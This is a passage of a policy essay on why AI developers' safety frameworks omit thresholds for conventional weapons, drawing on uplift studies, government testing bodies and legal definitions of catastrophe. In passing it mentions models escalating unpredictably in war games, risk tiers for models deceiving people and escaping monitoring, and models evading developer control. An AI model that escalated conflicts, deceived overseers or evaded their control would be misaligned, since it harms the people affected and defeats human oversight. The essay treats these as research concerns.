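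Other guidance has already moved toward more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised without announcement in April 2026. The new text describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

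A company that defers to public law on autonomous weapons therefore defers largely to its customer's internal rules. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, go further and say that no binding standards govern how states design, validate or deploy military AI. That seems too strong if it means that no law applies, since the laws of war cover weapons with or without AI. It is fairer as a complaint about technical standards, because none of the rules above limits, for example, how often a targeting model may mistake a civilian car for a military one.

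### Where civilian AI rules stop

In Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, European lawmakers also exempted AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. According to the act's preamble, public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. A company can reasonably agree with a legislature that has authority over 27 countries that military AI belongs under a different body of law.

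But the exemption depends on the word "exclusively". The act still covers a chatbot sold to the public, even if a defense ministry also buys it. The act has separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Under the accompanying code of practice, companies are to assess four named risks (CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and look for others. European law thus gives developers a reason to leave military products out of their frameworks, but little reason to ignore the weapons information their public chatbots can provide.

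The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by more than 30 countries, follows a similar pattern. Its chapters on malicious use cover criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, but the report has no chapter on military AI. One could read this as governments keeping military matters for other forums, though Khlaaf and colleagues would probably see it as more of the neglect they describe. The omission fits both readings, so it is weak evidence for either.

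### The TRAINS Taskforce

The argument would be much stronger if a government were testing models for military capability, because the subject would then be examined even if developers left it out of their frameworks.

The American government announced an arrangement of this kind on November 20, 2024. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, introduced the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) and listed "conventional military capabilities" among its areas for research and testing, alongside nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The founding members included the Defense Department, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.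 No AI company could assemble comparable expertise on weapons. The members were to develop new evaluation methods and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

One of the members was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon office that signed the July 2025 contracts with four developers. The office therefore helped both to assess the dangers of military AI and to buy it. That does not necessarily bias the assessment, and a buyer has good reasons to know what a product can do, but its interests differ from an independent examiner's.

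The taskforce still exists, at least formally. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary re-established the AI Safety Institute, which chaired the taskforce, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST says that by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. But the center's public mandate does not mention conventional weapons. The U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The center has since changed its name again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the same three examples.

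The words "such as" leave room for other risks, and the unclassified part of the work is unlikely to include tests of missile design. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 that allow for classified testing. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from the TRAINS Taskforce regularly provide feedback. The announcement does not list the risks that the evaluators examine.

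What officials have said about priorities since then does not suggest that conventional weapons are among them:

- The government's own capability threshold, which three agencies set under the June 2026 order according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, measures cyber capability.
- A bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) provides for classified and unclassified evaluations of national security risks, and names cybersecurity and CBRN threats.
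- The center's first benchmark with the company Scale AI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, consists of 600 questions about chemistry.

Secret work could still be going on. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, so we can infer little from the absence of published results on weapons. But an extensive secret program at the center seems less likely because, according to the same report, it has $10 million a year and no permanent leader. The national laboratories or the Pentagon could be doing the testing instead.

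The government planned a division of labor, but there is no public evidence that it has tested a commercial model for conventional military capability. The GAO did test public chatbots on bombs and drone attacks, but it did so at a senator's request and does not normally test AI models.

Even a thriving government program would do only part of what a threshold does. It could tell a developer that a model gives substantial help with guided missiles, but the developer would still have to decide whether to filter those answers, monitor users or delay the release. Without a threshold, the developer has made no public commitment to do any of these. It could make that commitment quite easily by adopting a threshold and using the government's tests to determine when a model has crossed it.

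### Nuclear weapons

Developers have not left out every weapon that states may lawfully own, since their frameworks have covered nuclear weapons. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked nuclear risk together with the other CBRN risks. Anthropic's thresholds included it until the February 2026 rewrite, and Google DeepMind's still do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-armed states and commits them to negotiate toward disarmament, but it does not ban their arsenals in the meantime. A later treaty, in force since 2021, bans nuclear weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

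Defenders of the authority argument can reasonably reply that a nuclear threshold supports a rule governments have already made. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five recognized nuclear-weapon states from helping others get nuclear weapons, and forbids its other members from acquiring them. Missiles have only weaker equivalents, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries.

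That does distinguish the two cases, but it abandons the original claim. If a nuclear threshold is legitimate because it keeps the weapon from people who should not have it, the lawfulness of the American arsenal is irrelevant. A threshold for missile design could have the same purpose. Developers also do not otherwise restrict their frameworks to unlawful activities. The frameworks cover the automation of AI research, which is legal everywhere, and cyber operations, which states also conduct lawfully.

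Developers have since retreated from nuclear thresholds, but OpenAI explained this by citing classified knowledge and scarce material, not the rights of nuclear-armed states. The nuclear case also shows that a company can respect the government's authority and still act. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American arsenal, on a classifier to detect worrying nuclear conversations with its Claude models. The agency contributed expertise that Anthropic could not lawfully have gathered itself, and Anthropic used the classifier on its own traffic. Companies and governments could in principle make a similar arrangement for missiles.

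### Foreign users and export law

A threshold can exempt the developer's own government, so a company could filter answers only for the public and foreign customers. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American parent company, would have the awkward task of deciding which government counts as its own, and allied armies might resent getting less access than the American army. But governments routinely make such distinctions between countries when they license arms exports.

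Defenders of leaving out a conventional-weapons threshold can argue that export law makes one redundant, since the state already decides which foreigners may have military technology. In the United States, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover weapons and "technical data", which is broadly the information needed to design, make, operate or repair an item on the government's munitions list. Giving such data to a foreign person counts as an export even if both people are in the United States.

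The definition can in principle cover a model's answer, because it depends on what the information is and has no exception for machine-written text. If a chatbot gave a foreign engineer unpublished design details of a missile seeker, the developer could have a serious legal problem.

The rules leave out much of what a model might do. They exclude information in the public domain and general scientific and engineering principles taught in schools and universities. Models learn largely from public text, and they may help by choosing the right published facts, combining them and correcting the user's mistakes. The definition does not settle whether a new combination of public facts is itself public. The regulations also do not cover an American citizen in the United States who asks how to arm a drone.

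Controls on the models themselves are also incomplete. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it announced that May that it would rescind the rule. The rule never applied to models whose weights anyone can download. The department reportedly suspended two Anthropic models in June 2026, which suggests that it can act against a particular model when alarmed, but its concern in that case was cyber capability.

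Export law also depends on someone knowing what the model can do. A developer that has never tested its model on missile guidance cannot tell whether it is giving controlled technical data to foreign users, and neither can the officials who would enforce the rules. The obvious way to find out is to run the tests that a working threshold would require. Export law therefore seems a better argument for measuring military capability than for leaving it out of safety frameworks.

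### Whether developers had this reason

Even if the authority argument is sound, it may not be why the threshold is missing. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the government announced the TRAINS Taskforce, so the taskforce cannot explain the original omission. The companies could have been relying on older arms law, or on a general sense that weapons were the Pentagon's responsibility, but OpenAI, at least, did not give either reason in its framework.

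Officials have not told companies to leave dangerous capabilities to the state. Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as saying that companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about the "weaponization potential" of their models. He was talking about cyber weapons, and Anthropic's Mythos in particular, but it would be odd to hold companies responsible for their models' cyber capabilities and not for what the models can do with explosives.

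Anthropic's most relevant reason for not testing its models on weapons development was that AI research is easier to assess, not that weapons are a matter for governments.

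## The case for measurement difficulty

Anthropic's remark that AI research is easier to assess than other fields suggests that measurement difficulty, rather than sales or respect for governments, could explain the missing thresholds. A developer might believe that a model could give dangerous help with missiles but not know how to tell when a model had reached that point. It might then think it better to leave the threshold out than to publish one that nobody can test.

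Measurement difficulty explains some of the missing thresholds better than others. Developers also keep thresholds in domains where their measurements are poor, which counts against this explanation.

### What a working threshold needs

To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold for uplift, a developer needs a threat model, a baseline showing what people can do without AI, a test task that stands in for the real one, expert graders, and a cut-off. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, has all five. It measured how much an unreleased model helped non-experts plan attacks with CBRN weapons.

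The threat model was a person with a little relevant education, typically a college course or two, who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. In the nuclear scenario, the person was smuggling material. Because volunteers could not carry out a real attack, they wrote a plan for one. Some of the 527 participants planned with only an ordinary search engine, which was the baseline. Others had the model from the start, and the rest planned without it and then used it to revise their plans.

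Experts scored the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if, for both new and revised plans, it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then trained the model to address the problem and updated its content filters. When the researchers retested the model, it no longer exceeded the cut-offs.

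The study also shows why testing the model alone isn't enough. Across the four domains, experts rated between 19 percent (biology) and 69 percent (chemistry) of the model's instructions as equal to an expert's. Yet in three of the four, people using the model did not produce materially better plans than people using a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends that developers publish separate scores for the person alone, the model alone, and the two together.

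Even this study falls well short of measuring the danger, because it relied on experts' estimates of whether a plan would work, and nobody could check those estimates.

### Applying this to conventional weapons

A developer could use much the same method to test whether a model helps a novice use explosives or drones. The baseline would again be a search engine, the task would be a written plan, and bomb disposal or counterterrorism experts could grade it. The GAO's exercise with public chatbots, in which outside experts judged the attack plans, had some of these parts. A developer could repeat it with and without a model and compare the results. Measurement difficulty therefore does not explain well why the frameworks lack a novice threshold.

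Help to a state is much harder to measure, and the first difficulty is defining the threat model. A nerve agent is dangerous no matter who has it, but better missile guidance might help one country start a war and another deter one. The developer would have to say which states it is concerned about and what harm it expects from them.

Setting a conventional-weapons threshold would also require deciding which AI systems to test. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026; this is Ritwik Gupta of Berkeley, not Rahul Gupta of the Amazon study) argues that small, specialized models can matter more in war than the largest language models. It cites Ukraine, whose forces use modest hardware to run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. If the argument is right, a threshold for frontier models would miss part of the danger, although a frontier model might still help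 engineers build the small ones.

The baseline, meaning what an arms program could do without the model, is even harder to establish, because most of that information is secret and it varies from state to state. A model might add nothing for a country with decades of experience in missile design but save years for one that is just starting. OpenAI's baseline for novices, the tools of 2021, is little help in estimating what a national weapons laboratory could do.

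A test task is difficult to find because a state needs much more than a design to field a weapon. It also needs suppliers, factories, test ranges and trained crews, and it then has to use the weapon against an opponent who adapts. If the delay is at the factory, a model could halve the time engineers spend on a design without bringing the weapon into service any sooner.

The best graders would be people who build or assess weapons for a living. Many hold security clearances that restrict what they may tell a company, and some work for the developer's customers. This obstacle has shrunk as developers have agreed to classified testing with the government, so it better explains why they first left out conventional-weapons thresholds than why they still do.

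Finally, conventional weapons have no obvious cut-off for a threshold. Developers can define a biological threshold by casualties, as Amazon did when it set a minimum of 100. A 10 percent gain in a missile's accuracy might decide a battle or make no difference, depending on the other side's defenses and whether it is using the same AI model.

A threshold for models that run weapons autonomously raises fewer of these problems. The danger comes from the model's own actions, which a developer could score in a simulator, as engineers do with other control systems. The results might not carry over to a real battlefield, but the developer would not need to know what a foreign laboratory can do.

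Measurement difficulty is therefore most convincing as an explanation for the missing threshold on help to states. Lost sales also explain that absence well, so it is weak evidence for favoring either explanation. The absence of an autonomous threshold is more informative, because such a threshold would be easier to test but might still put off a military customer.

### How hard biology has been to measure

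Researchers still struggle to measure uplift in biology, the domain they have studied most. The best evidence is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks, or 39 four-hour sessions, to work through tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories commonly use.

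The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Five people in the internet group finished the sequence (6.6 percent), compared with four in the AI group (5.2 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. Models had outscored experts on written biology tests, but that ability did not help novices finish. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

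The models may still have helped. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through most of the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The models date from the middle of 2025, so the trial is weak evidence about what today's models would do.

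The trial was too small for the question, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose 10 percent of novices succeed at a task without AI, and researchers want to know whether AI raises this to 20 percent. They will accept a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect that isn't there, and they want an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. (Statisticians call that chance the study's power.) The number of people they need in each group is approximately:

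n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 − 0.10)² = 196

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent chance. The middle term reflects how much the results would vary by luck, and the last is the square of the difference the researchers hope to find. They would need almost 400 people in total. Because the difference is squared, small effects take many more people to detect. Finding a rise from 10 to 15 percent would take about 680 people in each group.

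Hong and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect, expecting 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. So few people completed the tasks that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 6.6 percent to 13.2 percent would take roughly 320 people per group.

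A well-funded team could recruit 640 students. It could not recruit 640 missile laboratories and keep AI from half of them.

Even with enough participants, it is hard to compare people working with AI to people working without it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines increasingly include AI, so a group meant to work without it may get its help anyway. Participants can also use a chatbot at home or share what they have learned.

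Some methods of studying uplift are less demanding. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats such studies mainly as a way to describe how people work with AI and where they fail, so the usual rules about statistical power apply less strictly. A developer could study weapons engineering this way by watching a few retired engineers work on a harmless design problem with and without a model. It would not get a precise estimate of uplift, but it would learn more than if it ran no study.

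### Thresholds that came before good tests

Developers adopted biological thresholds in 2023 before they had a reliable measure of uplift, so they did not treat one as a requirement. Much of the work on measurement came later, including the trial by Hong and colleagues, which the Frontier Model Forum helped fund. There appears to be no comparable trial for conventional weapons, and this may be partly because nobody in the industry has made one a priority. If so, the lack of a good test is partly a result of the missing thresholds rather than their cause.

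The frameworks also allow for imperfect evidence. OpenAI's advisory group need not follow test scores, and Anthropic says in its framework that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic instead asks for analysis and a strong argument, which a developer could also provide for weapons development.

Anthropic's assessment of AI research, the field it calls more tractable, has also had problems. The company's February 2026 Risk Report, one of its regular accounts of the dangers its models pose, relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the evidence and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options. It said it would probably have disagreed, on the original evidence alone, with Anthropic's conclusion that the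 risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

Even so, AI research is probably easier to assess than weapons research. Anthropic can watch its own engineers and compare their progress with its own past, but it cannot see inside an arms manufacturer. This is a reason to start with AI research, but it does not show that a rough assessment of weapons research would be worthless.

METR ended up agreeing with Anthropic's conclusion on other grounds. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites later evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. A lack of public reports is much weaker evidence when the research is on weapons, because a state that automated its missile research would probably keep quiet, whereas a company that automated its drug research might well announce it.

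Defenders of the measurement explanation can reply that an engineered pandemic could kill so many people that developers should set a threshold for that risk even if their tests are poor, but that conventional weapons do not justify the same precaution. That is reasonable, but it means that frameworks omit conventional weapons because developers consider them less dangerous, not because they are harder to test.

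### Existing tests for conventional weapons

Researchers have built tests that touch on conventional weapons, but none of the main kinds measures uplift.

Refusal benchmarks come closest to the novice threshold. Researchers give a model harmful requests and count how often it complies. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has a category for indiscriminate weapons that includes high-yield explosives alongside CBRN weapons. BeaverTails, an earlier dataset of harmful questions and answers, puts weapons in the same category as drugs and banned substances. These benchmarks test a model's safeguards more than its ability. A model that always refuses gets a perfect score regardless of its ability, and it loses points for complying even if its instructions are useless. The benchmarks also don't compare the model's help with what a person could find using a search engine.

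Knowledge tests have other weaknesses. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so it does not cover conventional arms. Gupta and Reddie point out that a model can answer detailed questions about chemistry without being able to work out a procedure. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that even when a model can explain a procedure, a novice may not be able to carry it out.

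War-game studies test the choices language models make when they play national leaders or their advisers. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) reports a simulated conflict in which five models acted for countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. These results are a reason to be careful about letting a model advise a commander, but they don't measure technical skill, and a model that never escalated could still be very good at designing missiles.

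Gupta and Reddie propose benchmarks for "weaponization", roughly defined as an AI system being used, or being immediately able, to cause harm, give one side a decisive advantage in conflict, or make either much easier. Evaluators would specify the data, scoring, conditions and hardware for each benchmark. One military example would test how accurately a system recognizes targets in images when its sensors are damaged. Another would test whether a group of machines can still finish a task after simulated losses. They want an independent body to run these tests, partly because developers have conflicting incentives.

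These are proposals, with no reported results. The military examples would also measure the system by itself, not how much it improves on what an armed force can already do, so they are a poor fit for the threshold on helping states. They would suit the threshold on autonomous weapons quite well, and a developer that wanted one could start with material that is already public, including xView, a large set of labeled overhead images.

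Developers also have evidence from their own users. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), published in September, lists conventional weapons development as one of seven areas in which the company stopped people from misusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Case studies cannot establish uplift, because nobody knows what the users would have managed without the model. But they show who asks for help and what they want, and developers need that information to start building a threat model. Anthropic evidently considers the subject clear enough to monitor, so it seems clear enough to study as well.

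### What OpenAI did in 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 revision offers a way to test the measurement explanation, because it created research categories for risks the company could not yet measure. OpenAI says these categories are for abilities that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, or that are not dangerous in themselves but could weaken its safeguards against other risks.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons there, citing the need for classified information. The category covers help with creating a radiological threat, or with developing or obtaining a nuclear one "while remaining undetected". OpenAI promised to consult American national security officials about how to assess these risks. It also moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication there, because its threat models were not mature enough. In each case, a risk that was hard to assess stayed in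 the framework.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework altogether, but its reason was the severity of the risk, not the difficulty of measuring it. It added that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole.

If OpenAI had left out conventional weapons mainly because they were hard to measure, we would expect them to be among the research categories. State weapons programs closely resemble the nuclear case, since both involve secret knowledge, expensive equipment and a need for official help. OpenAI could also have borrowed the phrase about remaining undetected, which would have focused the research on covert programs rather than its own government's.

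Conventional weapons did not get a research category, so something other than measurement difficulty probably kept them out. OpenAI may have thought the harm was not severe enough, as with persuasion, or that armed forces could already cause it without AI, which would fail the company's requirement that a risk be new. It may have thought the subject belonged to governments, or it may have been considering its customers. It is also possible that nobody proposed including them.

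Developers can also disagree about what is measurable. OpenAI put radiological weapons in a research category, while Gupta and colleagues tested for radiological uplift, apparently without needing a classified setting, and found more of it than in any other area. For nuclear weapons, they tested models on plans to smuggle material instead of plans to build a bomb. A developer could narrow the question about conventional weapons in the same way.

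### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has promised to be more open about how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess. Its framework requires each Risk Report to document the criteria for that choice, and the February 2026 report has an appendix titled "Threat model criteria".

The same report has a section on Claude Gov, a version of the model that Anthropic built for national security customers. The section appears among the alignment assessments, which look for signs that a model might act against its developers' intentions but do not measure how much it helps with weapons.

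Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes updated thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the risks the report covers as autonomy, automated AI research, and the production of biological and chemical weapons. Conventional weapons are not a separate item on that list, and the list does not show whether they failed one of Anthropic's criteria or the company never considered them.

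The framework could cover weapons research only through its section on automated research, which names it. METR notes that Anthropic acknowledged in February that many types of automated research could be dangerous. This concern had become more pressing by August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company saw signs that its models' ability to automate research and development was accelerating. As models get better at research in general, evaluating them only on AI research "for now" becomes harder to justify.

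Anthropic's proposals for regulation suggest that it considers more than ease of testing when deciding which risks to prioritize. It recommends that developers' legal obligations prioritize biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of those three worse. Under that rule, even if a model's ability to transform missile design were easy to test, it would not be a priority unless it also increased one of the other dangers.

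## The case for a focus on catastrophe

Anthropic's legal priorities make sense if safety frameworks exist to prevent a small class of enormous harms. On this view, developers wrote the frameworks with events such as an engineered pandemic in mind and left out conventional weapons because a bomb or a drone rarely kills on that scale. Military contracts need not have influenced that decision.

The industry gives much the same rationale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes frameworks as an extra layer of scrutiny for the most severe risks, on top of a developer's ordinary risk policies. It describes them as especially valuable when a model adds danger beyond that of existing tools such as search engines, the harm could be very large, there is a credible path to that harm, and it could be sudden or irreversible. These conditions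 closely resemble OpenAI's five criteria. OpenAI adds that its other safety work covers many lesser harms, and that it set a high bar in its framework so that the gravest risks would get attention "commensurate with their magnitude".

Executives do seem to worry about catastrophic harm. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of an attack with "casualties potentially in the millions". Donors may have encouraged the same focus. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article about a terrorism benchmark built by Tech Against Terrorism, complains that philanthropic money for AI safety comes mostly from a few funders concerned with catastrophic and existential risk. If so, people working on AI safety had a reason to concentrate on the largest harms whether or not any developer sold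 to a military.

OpenAI does not give this reason for leaving out conventional weapons, however, so we have to work out whether its criteria would exclude them.

### How large a catastrophe has to be

Developers and legislators use very different numbers to define catastrophic harm. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act each have their own definition. New York's legislature revised its definition before the law took effect, as the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The governor signed the final version of the act in March 2026, and it applies from January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum also points to the British government's National Risk Register as a comparison.

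| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds or more |
| RAISE Act, original | Death or serious injury of 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, final | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion |
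| SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times as high as California's for people and 200 times as high for monetary damage. California's legislators also lowered their threshold. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that an earlier draft required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

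Anthropic's first framework used figures like OpenAI's, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. Anthropic has since used the phrase "fundamental destabilization of global systems", without a number. A single bombing would almost certainly not qualify, but a new weapon that upset the balance between major powers might.

Many ordinary bombings would pass the two states' numerical tests. The truck bomb that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 killed 168 people, more than three times California's figure. But both laws also require the harm to come about in particular ways, and both name CBRN weapons. Under SB 53, a model must do one of three things:

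- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the three kinds of conduct as alternatives to the death toll, but the act requires both a large loss in a single incident and one of those kinds of conduct.

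The definition would therefore not cover a chatbot that taught someone to build the Oklahoma City bomb, which killed 168 people. It could cover a model that steered armed drones into a crowd without human supervision, because a person who did that would be guilty of murder. The act excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so this provision would not cover a lawful American strike. New York's law uses the same general categories, according to Cooley.

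The catastrophe argument cannot explain why legislators treated those two killings differently, since either could exceed the numerical limit. They may have thought that help with a bomb was nothing new, or that other criminal laws already dealt with it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from its Preparedness Framework, describes how the company complies with California's act and the European code of practice. It adopts the legislators' lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and its categories are the four risks named in the European code. A large truck bomb would exceed the death threshold, yet OpenAI has no category for explosives, so the size of the harm cannot explain their absence from this document.

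OpenAI includes California's wording about murder in its loss-of-control category. But the risk tiers for that category concern how well a model completes complex tasks, deceives people and escapes monitoring. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and none concerns finding or attacking a target, so the clause doesn't set a working threshold for autonomous weapons.

### Where the list of domains came from

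The domains were broader at the start. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, an influential proposal for testing models for dangerous abilities. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the nine abilities they listed was "weapons acquisition", which covered gaining access to existing weapons systems and helping to build new ones. Their main example was a biological weapon, but the description would also fit a missile. They counted tens of thousands of deaths as an extreme harm, as well as serious political disruption such as the outbreak of war between states.

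Within months, governments and companies were using a narrower list. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test for biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities and self-replication, among other things. President Biden's executive order that October defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that could seriously threaten security, and gave three examples: helping non-experts with CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. The order introduced these examples with "such as", so it did not exclude conventional weapons, but it did not prompt companies to consider them.

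President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its three examples persist almost unchanged in the three domains of the Frontier Model Forum's consensus and the three kinds of conduct in SB 53.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, and four more have joined since, according to METR. The commitments do not list risk domains or name any type of weapon, so each company could choose which domains to cover. They mostly made similar choices. By February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) described CBRN and advanced cyber risks as typical of those that frameworks address.

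METR's December 2025 summary of twelve frameworks shows that developers chose similar risks to cover. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons in some form, and eleven cover cyberattacks or malware. The summary does not list conventional weapons for any of them.

Some companies clearly borrowed from others. OpenAI acknowledges that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's, and it credits METR with first proposing this type of policy. The wording of thresholds also overlaps. Microsoft's highest CBRN level includes a model that gives meaningful help to an expert developing "a highly dangerous novel threat". OpenAI's highest level refers to an expert developing "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", a phrase OpenAI has used since 2023, before Microsoft had a framework.

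The companies consulted many of the same experts and worried about the same dangers, so shared wording does not prove that a company copied the list without thinking about it. Some also made their own additions, such as child sexual exploitation in Cohere's framework and large-scale unlawful discrimination in NVIDIA's. Still, a company that adapts an existing list can inherit an omission without having any motive for it. This is a good explanation for companies that wrote their frameworks late, but a less convincing one for Anthropic and OpenAI, which wrote theirs early and have changed their domains since.

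### A bombing by a small group

If a few people with little training used a model to build a large bomb, the important OpenAI criteria would be severity, novelty (whether anyone could have done this with the tools of 2021) and speed (whether the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy).

Even the worst bombings usually fall below OpenAI's severity threshold. The Madrid train bombings of 2004 killed about 190 people and injured around 2,000, not all of them gravely. A truck bomb in Mogadishu in 2017, among the deadliest ever, killed 587 people, according to a Somali government committee. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners, so conventional means can reach the threshold, but they very rarely do. AI has not changed this so far. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, and links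 them to more than 70 deaths in total.

The case for novelty is also weak, because people built all these bombs without AI. But OpenAI also asks whether the same kind of attacker could have built them without AI at the same cost. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, 15 of 27 models gave at least one answer about CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond what the researchers could find online. Nine gave accurate, usable instructions, some for making explosives. The pilot did not test whether a novice could follow them, so it cannot answer OpenAI's question.

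A bombing easily meets the speed criterion, but a risk has to meet every criterion, so failing on severity is enough to exclude it. The catastrophe argument is strong in this case, and it helps explain something that commercial incentives don't explain well, because developers have little commercial reason to avoid a threshold for novices.

Critics could object that OpenAI tracks chemical weapons even though terrorists have killed fewer people with them than with bombs. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, a twelfth as many as the Oklahoma City truck bomb. OpenAI can reply that the attackers used impure sarin and spread it crudely, so a more competent group might have killed far more. Truck bombs have less potential to become deadlier, because a truck can carry only so much explosive.

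The other objection is that small attacks add up. OpenAI does not require the thousands of deaths to occur in a single event, and its lower biological and chemical threshold partly concerns attacks becoming more frequent. The Institute for Economics and Peace counted about 7,500 deaths from terrorism worldwide in 2024. If AI raised that number by 27 percent, about 2,000 more people would die each year. Nothing suggests that AI has had such an effect, but a developer that wanted to rule it out would have to study conventional attacks.

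### A drone attack by a non-state group

Individual drone attacks have killed fewer people than the worst bombings. One of the deadliest struck a military graduation ceremony in Homs, Syria, in October 2023. No group claimed the attack, which killed at least 89 people by the government's count. Killing 2,000 people would take more than 20 attacks of that size.

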